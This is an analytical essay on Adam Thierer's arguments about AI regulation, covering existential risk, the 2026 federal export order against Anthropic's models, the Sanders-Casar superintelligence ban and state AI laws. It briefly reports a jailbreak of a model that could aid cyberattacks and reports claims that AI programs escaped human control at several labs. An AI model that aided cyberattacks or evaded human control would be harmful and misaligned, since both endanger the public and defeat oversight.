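Congress has left in place the statutes that give agencies their binding powers, but plans and advice depend on who runs the agency, and some did not last. The EEOC took its AI guidance off its website in January 2025, days after Donald Trump returned to office. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew the rule on predictive analytics that had followed from its chairman's plans. Discriminating by algorithm is still illegal for employers, but they have less official help understanding how the law applies.

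Thierer showed that the "Wild West" label is wrong. His list is less useful as an answer to people who want to license frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Most of the nine agencies deal with a particular product, industry or type of wrongdoing, and none of the listed powers lets an official examine a general-purpose model before release to find out whether it could help someone build a weapon. Thierer allowed that gaps might need filling later. His FDA example also shows that advance approval of AI already exists in medicine. That fits his preference for rules by sector, but it shifts the question to where approval should be required.

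### Existential risk and control of computing

Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In the R Street study, Thierer asked whether global control of AI was practical and whether it might create even greater existential risks. He introduced the study to TLF readers in a post of 16 June 2023, *Do We Need Global Government to Address AI Risk?*

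In the study, Thierer argues mainly against Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom had written that the approach to existential risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error". No one would be left to learn from an extinction, so Thierer's main reason for early release does not apply. Thierer replied that this does not automatically make precaution the right default, because Bostrom himself accepted that halting technology would require stopping invention almost everywhere. Bostrom preferred to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He suggested limits on materials, equipment and dangerous information, as well as deterrence, more risk assessment, and surveillance backed by the power to intervene.

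Thierer accepted some precautionary regulation of autonomous weapons and thought that deterrence, risk assessment and limits on materials might help. He rejected mass surveillance. Because the same research serves good and bad purposes, he argued, inspectors would have to watch scientists everywhere in real time. Scientists might abandon useful work for fear of losing trade secrets, while rogue states and terrorists would hide their research. The monitoring would also give governments a powerful means of repression. At a Brookings event in September 2023, Thierer warned against replacing a hypothetical existential risk from powerful AI with a "very real" one from authoritarian control of computation and science.

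It is a stretch to call only one of these dangers real, because nobody has built a worldwide surveillance system for AI research and both are predictions. Thierer has better historical precedents, since repressive governments are more common than runaway machines. But a national licence for a handful of companies is much narrower than Bostrom's surveillance, and Thierer would have to show why one would lead to the other.

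Thierer's argument about treaties relies on past cheating. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly developed them on a massive scale, and South Africa and Iraq also ignored it. Nuclear agreements have a better record. The world had more than 63,000 nuclear weapons in the 1980s and fewer than 14,000 by the time of the study. Thierer credited international effort for part of the fall, but added that nuclear weapons are also extremely expensive to make. He thought material costs would not limit software in the same way.

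That contrast now looks doubtful for the most advanced AI. The study described AI research as something people could do at home on consumer hardware, citing an article from 2016. Yet in September 2026 Thierer and a co-author cited a projection that companies would spend $10.3 trillion on the AI build-out between 2025 and 2032. Data centres on that scale are hard to hide. Once a company has trained a model, though, anyone who obtains the file can copy it. Governments therefore have a better chance of controlling the training of frontier models than their spread. Even an imperfect treaty could provide more time, which is what the pause letter's signatories wanted.

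Thierer's preferred remedy for technological problems is usually more innovation. This works when the remedy arrives soon enough, as when programmers use AI to find and repair software flaws before criminals exploit them, but not against a catastrophe that leaves no time to respond. The TLF post also cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who predicted in 1951 that human life might end before the end of the century unless the world united under one government. Russell was wrong, but one failed prediction is weak evidence about a different technology, and governments did negotiate the arms treaties that Thierer partly credits for the outcome.

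### The forecast about Congress

On 17 October 2023 Thierer predicted on the TLF that Congress would pass no AI-related legislation that session. He blamed the breadth of the subject, the number of competing interests, and the attention going to extreme ideas such as licences and new agencies.

The forecast was right about the laws Thierer had in mind, since that Congress ended in January 2025 without creating an AI agency, a licensing system or general rules for AI. Taken literally, it was wrong, because the annual defence acts included provisions on military AI. It was also a fairly safe prediction. Three months after making it, Thierer complained that Congress could not do even basic things in technology policy, which makes it less likely that extreme AI proposals were the main obstacle to legislation.

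Congress did not act, but President Joe Biden issued a broad executive order on AI 13 days after the forecast.

### The Anthropic order of June 2026

The executive branch also made the most forceful federal intervention so far. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). According to the legal site Lawfare, the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model, as opposed to the chips used to train one.

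The government was worried that a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards, could help people carry out cyberattacks. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). According to another Lawfare article, Anthropic's position was that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak exposing a few minor vulnerabilities. The government already knew about them, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too.

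Two days later, Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute attacked the order on Substack. They had already opposed a call by Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, for an "FDA for AI", which the administration later walked back. In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, Chilson and Thierer (2026) argued that an unexplained order was worse, because companies would hold back new models if the government might withdraw them at any time for secret reasons. They accused Anthropic of whipping up panic about AI but thought its critics were wrong to celebrate. A later R Street commentary, *The Fable Fiasco*, called the order unworkable, since users can disguise their location and an American can forward a model's answers abroad.

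Some people worried about AI risk also objected. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, argued that the order lacked a clear safety standard, slowed the most safety-focused laboratory and could hold back American developers relative to Chinese ones. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone could download.

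A few days before the order, Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block a model's deployment if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks of four specified kinds. Gyges (2026) quotes the proposal in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* and concludes that Anthropic had in effect requested its own punishment. That is unfair to Amodei, because the order had neither the outside assessment nor the limits he wanted. Anthropic still supports a power to block unsafe models, provided that it comes through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

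Amodei's proposal is harder for Thierer to answer than the broad licensing ideas of 2023. It would not require anyone to prove a model harmless in every use, and it would give companies the published standards that Chilson and Thierer found missing. They too asked Congress for a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", with clear standards and civilian control. But they rejected the kind of pre-release licensing they expected Anthropic to propose, so the main remaining dispute is whether officials should be able to block a model's public release.

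The Anthropic order was an *ex post* measure like the Tesla recall that Thierer had praised, since Fable 5 was already on the market, and it too ended with a repair. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained new filters that, by its account, blocked the jailbreak techniques 99.9 percent of the time. CyberScoop reported that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the filters. Anthropic expected them to flag harmless coding requests more often, too. The episode suggests that a remedy after release can be as arbitrary as a licence if the law sets no standard for using it.

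### The Sanders-Casar bill

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, two leading progressives, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would submit plans before development and need approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individual violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary of the bill, compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

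Thierer and Nicholas Thielman responded five days later in *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), published by R Street. They objected to the prison terms, the new department and a pause with no fixed end, and predicted damage to growth, security and free speech. They also said the bill contradicted Sanders's earlier proposals for the public to own half of the leading AI companies and share their profits, since a restricted industry would earn less. They suggested the real aim might be government control.

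The contradiction is only partial, because someone can want both a smaller AI industry and a public share of its profits. The bill's definitions are a bigger weakness. The summary defines superintelligence to include systems that "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is much wider than the usual meaning, and could cover systems that companies already sell or soon will. The bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", one of which is the capacity to deceive people.

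Casar replied to critics that the bill would not pause all AI and that no other industry sets its safety rules through voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. The sponsors answered the objection that a pause at home needs an agreement abroad by saying the bill would direct the government to seek one. Trump made such an agreement less likely the same week by repeating his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

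The bill has supporters inside the industry. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking personally, who thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. But the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, called for "a more measured approach".

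### Whether the evidence is now concrete

Thierer's standard is evidence of "concrete potential harm". Because the harm need only be potential, a safety test can count as evidence before anyone is hurt. By that standard, the evidence is much stronger than in 2023. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, presented the Sanders-Casar bill as a response to security lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which, as the companies acknowledged, AI programs had escaped human control. The Fable jailbreak was also concrete, though the parties disagreed about how serious it was.

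These events justify testing, incident reporting and some power to withdraw a model. They are much weaker evidence of a risk of extinction, since the jailbreak was repaired within weeks. The case for a permanent ban depends on a forecast about more capable systems, and Thierer's standard excludes arguments of that kind. Bostrom's objection to the standard still applies, because the first conclusive evidence of an existential catastrophe might be the catastrophe itself. A narrower blocking power like Amodei's would be easier to reconcile with permissionless innovation if Thierer accepted a failed safety test as the "compelling case" that his definition requires.

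## State AI laws, federal preemption and the blog's influence

By early 2024, state legislatures were doing more about AI than Congress, and Thierer turned his attention to them. In *We Need Federal Preemption of State & Local AI Regulation* (2024), a short Technology Liberation Front post of 22 January, he warned that state and local rules would inflict a "death-by-a-thousand-cuts" on AI. Individual rules in New York and California worried him, but he thought the combined effect of all the rules did more damage than any one of them. AI companies sell across state lines, so they have to follow all the rules at once. He wanted Congress to displace most of these rules under a national framework like the one it adopted for the internet in the 1990s.

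The post summarised Thierer's column for The Hill, *State and local meddling threatens to undermine the AI revolution*. His examples included a New York bill to tax employers who replace workers with software, and New York City's compulsory fairness audits for hiring algorithms.

In a hypothetical case, complying with one state's AI law costs a company $20,000 a year. Complying with thirty different state laws would then cost $600,000, which would hardly matter to Google but could put a ten-person start-up out of business. If the thirty states copied one another's laws, the company would do most of the work once and pay little more than $20,000. The harm therefore depends more on how much the states' rules differ than on how many states regulate.

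Thierer objected to what the state rules required as well as to the differences between them. A single strict national law would therefore not have satisfied him, and he feared that Congress would pass one and leave the state rules in place. He wanted a careful, light-touch federal statute but thought Congress was incapable of passing it.

### California's SB 1047

Thierer's main example soon became SB 1047, a bill California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Thierer's author feed on the TLF has no post devoted to the bill. He made his case on Medium and R Street's site, and the blog listed those pieces.

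The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, along with some expensive modified versions. Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill forbade release if there was an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.

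From 2026, outside auditors would check compliance every year. Developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general could sue them. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or $10 million for a model that used $100 million of computing. Penalties for repeat violations could be three times as high.

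Thierer set out his objections to SB 1047 in May 2024 in *California and Other States Threaten to Derail the AI Revolution*, published by R Street. As then drafted, the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division, funded by fees from the companies it regulated, that could demand annual certifications under threat of criminal liability. He also argued that liability for modified versions would deter open-source developers, who let anyone download and change their models. In June he and nine others signed the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), objecting that developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused".

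Amendments dealt with several of these points. The final bill replaced the division with a nine-member board, provided for civil lawsuits, and required "reasonable care" from developers instead of a guarantee. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, stressed that developers would need no licence or advance clearance. They would have to run safety tests that the largest companies had already promised.

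Wiener was right that SB 1047 did not require developers to get a licence. It imposed duties before release, but developers decided for themselves whether they had met them, and the state could sue afterwards. Thierer's stronger point was that nobody knew exactly what an "unreasonable risk" was, and the GDPR had already shown how vague duties and large fines can paralyse companies.

The amendments did not resolve the open-source objection either. Wiener answered part of it by pointing out that developers would not have to shut down copies they no longer controlled. But the bill still barred developers from publishing a model if modified copies posed an unreasonable risk, even if other people modified them. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, had predicted in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that developers would stop releasing open models in response.

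Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Thierer celebrated the veto the next day in *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism*, quoting Newsom's concern for innovation. He argued that governments should regulate what AI systems do rather than their underlying capabilities. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, objected in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that once an unsafe system exists, nobody can enforce rules about how people use it. This objection is most convincing for models that anyone can download, since a company can still monitor and block users of a model on its own servers.

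In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Thierer only in part. He criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was making critical decisions or operating in a high-risk setting, which is close to Thierer's view. But he also worried that smaller models outside the bill might prove just as dangerous, which is a reason to regulate more models. He refused to wait for "a major catastrophe" and thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing, but Thierer's article mentioned none of these points.

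### The learning period

On 29 May 2024, while California was still debating SB 1047, Thierer's R Street essay "Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium" called for a pause on AI regulation, rather than on advanced AI development as the 2023 pause letter had. He attached the essay to his testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee a week later (Thierer, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*).

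Under the moratorium, Congress would block new general-purpose AI agencies, licensing schemes, "open-ended algorithmic liability", and state and local rules that interfered with a national market. Existing laws on civil rights, consumer protection and other subjects would still apply, and states would keep some authority over education, insurance and law enforcement. Thierer expected experts to use the time to learn which problems needed new rules. He did not say how long it should last.

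He cited two precedents. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on online commerce, and a 2004 law kept federal regulators from burdening the young commercial human spaceflight industry. Both were much narrower than a moratorium on AI rules, and the second restrained federal officials, not states. The tax law also shows that a temporary measure can become permanent, as Congress made it permanent in 2016.

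### What happened in Congress

In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) proposed the moratorium to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 3 April 2025. About six weeks later the committee approved a ten-year moratorium as part of President Trump's budget bill. The clause, quoted in the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, barred states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

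The moratorium restrained only the states, while Thierer had also wanted to block new federal agencies and licences. The journalist Gideon Lichfield thought it was much broader than Thierer's proposal in another way (Lichfield, 2025, *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*). He read Thierer's version as aimed at rules on people who build AI, and pointed out that most state laws restrict how people use it, such as by banning deepfakes in election campaigns. He would have supported Thierer's narrower version.

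Thierer backed the committee's version anyway. In his testimony *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, he argued that states could still pass "technology-neutral" rules, which treat AI like any other technology. He also cited Democratic governors who shared his worry about a patchwork of state laws. One of them, Jared Polis of Colorado, had signed a major AI law in 2024 despite doubts about it and now endorsed a federal moratorium.

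The House passed the budget bill on 22 May. The Senate's version would have denied federal broadband money to states that did not comply with the moratorium, according to an opinion article on Fox News. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the fight against the moratorium. She argued that it could let big technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025). On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

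According to The American Spectator's *Newsom Goes Easy on AI — for Now*, Thierer blamed the moratorium's failure for clearing the way for a "fear-based" agenda in Democratic states. He and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier later published an attack titled *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*. But almost every Republican senator had voted to remove the moratorium, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted to regulate AI in his state.

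In November 2025 Trump called on Congress to set one federal standard, though Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) described such a law as increasingly unlikely to pass. Republican leaders tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order's effect depends on the courts and on how much states want the money.

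### The laws that followed SB 1047

The states kept legislating. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order, as a Fox News commentary (2026) noted. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it will apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, give them 72 hours to report incidents, and carry fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

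Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). New York's 72-hour deadline and Illinois's audits both resemble duties in SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed.

These three laws are also fairly typical of the patchwork of state laws. California's 15-day reporting deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline differ but do not conflict, since a company that reports within 72 hours can meet both. Large developers can probably follow the strictest rule everywhere. Start-ups have more to fear from broad laws on hiring, lending or chatbots, which apply to the many businesses that use AI as well as the few that train the largest models.

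In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. The day after the election, Thierer predicted in the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026) that they would prefer investigations to working with the White House on a comprehensive AI law. That would leave the states to keep adding rules on chatbots, deepfakes, algorithmic pricing and robots. The forecast is plausible, but a Republican Congress had not passed preemption either. Juan Londoño of Cato was more hopeful in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026). He saw an opening for a light-touch law because any new law has to survive Trump's veto.

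### The federalism objection

Libertarians usually like decentralised government, and Thierer has described his R Street studies as a case for "bottom-up, polycentric" AI governance, with many centres of decision. Asking Washington to overrule 50 states looks inconsistent with that. Lichfield argued that if lawmakers want a learning period, it is hard to think of a better way to learn than to run 50 experiments at once. Thierer's case for permissionless innovation rests on trial and error, and it is not obvious why that should apply to products but not to laws.

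One reply is that a state's experiments can affect the rest of the country. SB 1047 would have covered any developer that did business in California, wherever it was based. Wiener presented this as a strength, since developers could not escape the law by moving. Thierer regarded it as one state governing the country. Frazier told Congress that the founders had given the federal government power over relations among the states to prevent this sort of economic friction. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz proposed that Congress write the rules for the national AI market and that states police fraud, discrimination and other harmful uses. Thierer could consistently accept that division, because the decentralisation he favours mainly involves companies, courts and standards bodies, not state legislatures. But the 2025 moratorium went further,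 since it also covered many state laws on harmful uses.

There is some evidence from the states against another reply, that governments rarely repeal bad experiments. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* describes how Utah gave its 2024 AI law an expiry date, so legislators had to decide whether to extend it. Polis called for a special session to deal with problems in Colorado's law before the law took effect.

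Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that a moratorium would undo existing state protections. They counted laws against AI-generated deepfake pornography in two-thirds of the states and against deceptive election material in half. Neil Chilson answered that many such protections could survive if legislators rewrote them to cover all technologies. Rewriting would work for a rule on disclosure or discrimination, but it is a poor fit for harms that only AI makes possible.

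Bruce Schneier's blog dismissed the complaint about a patchwork of state laws because makers of cars, toys, food and drugs all cope with local rules. Thierer's answer, in his September 2025 testimony *AI at a Crossroads*, was that Congress has overridden state law in several areas, including food and drug safety. But for drugs, Congress also created a strong federal regulator, the FDA, which Thierer does not want copied for AI. The moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with national ones. An article from the American Enterprise Institute argued that this would force Congress to act, because its members could no longer say the states were dealing with the problem. Thierer's own low opinion of Congress is a good reason to doubt that it would act.

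### Have the warnings come true?

Thierer often measured the threat by counting bills. He cited 585 pending state bills in May 2024, and *Don't let the states derail America's AI revolution* (2025) gave a count of nearly 900 AI measures less than three months into 2025. By May that year the count had passed 1,000, but it included federal bills and proposals merely to study AI. States had enacted about 100 measures by July, according to figures in Reason. Bill counts reflect legislators' interest in AI but are weak evidence of what companies have to pay.

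Predictions that companies would leave are easier to check in principle. Wiener said opponents had made the same prediction about California's privacy law and been wrong. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025) reported in November that companies were threatening to leave. By then, technology groups had fought a bill on children's use of chatbots, and Newsom had vetoed it. Threats to leave are easy to make, and they are useful in lobbying whether or not the company means them.

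SB 53 has been in force for 11 months. It did not stop Anthropic from releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, and the order that took the model offline came from the federal government. This counts against the fear that any state law on frontier models would cripple their developers. SB 53 mostly leaves small companies alone, so its record doesn't show whether the fear about them is justified. Nor does it show how many founders gave up on an idea after reading a draft bill. The European research on new apps suggests that regulation can deter founders in this way. A study of start-ups in states with and without broad AI laws would be better evidence than either side's anecdotes.

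### How much influence did the argument have?

Thierer testified to Congress about AI and state rules in June 2024, May 2025 and September 2025, and submitted testimony against state bills. Committees invite witnesses whose arguments their members want to hear, often because the members already agree with them. The results in the states were mixed. Thierer's list on the blog includes testimony and a joint letter to Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, against a bill on "high-risk" AI that Youngkin vetoed in March 2025. It also includes testimony against a Connecticut bill that the state senate passed in May 2025.

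Other opposition to SB 1047 was too strong to give Thierer much credit for the veto. The investment firms a16z (Andreessen Horowitz) and Y Combinator campaigned against the bill, as Fortune (2024) reported. Senior Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. Dozens of researchers at leading AI companies supported it, according to Gizmodo's *California Governor Vetoes AI Bill Aimed at Preventing Catastrophic Harms*. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the bill precautionary in *California's Effort to Strangle AI* the week Wiener introduced it, three months before Thierer's R Street article. Campaigners did use Thierer's article, which appears in the reading list of From the New World's *Block SB 1047*.

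The moratorium is the best evidence of real influence. Lichfield credited Thierer with first proposing a learning period for AI, and the Consumer Choice Center, an allied group, pointed readers to his work. Thierer also sent the proposal to the committee shortly before it acted. But the operative sentence of the House clause used none of the distinctive phrases from his essay and left out its federal half. Technology companies also had their own reasons to want state laws gone, so the timing doesn't show how much of the influence was his. Notes or statements from the members who drafted the clause would be much better evidence. Thierer probably supplied the idea and some of the justification, while others supplied the political force.

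Little of this influence came from the TLF. The January 2024 post advertised a newspaper column, and Thierer's feed shows only two more posts that year, both videos of panels. He testified as a fellow of R Street, which also published the learning-period essay. The blog contributed earlier, when Thierer used it, among other places, to develop and repeat the case for permissionless innovation before AI became a national issue.
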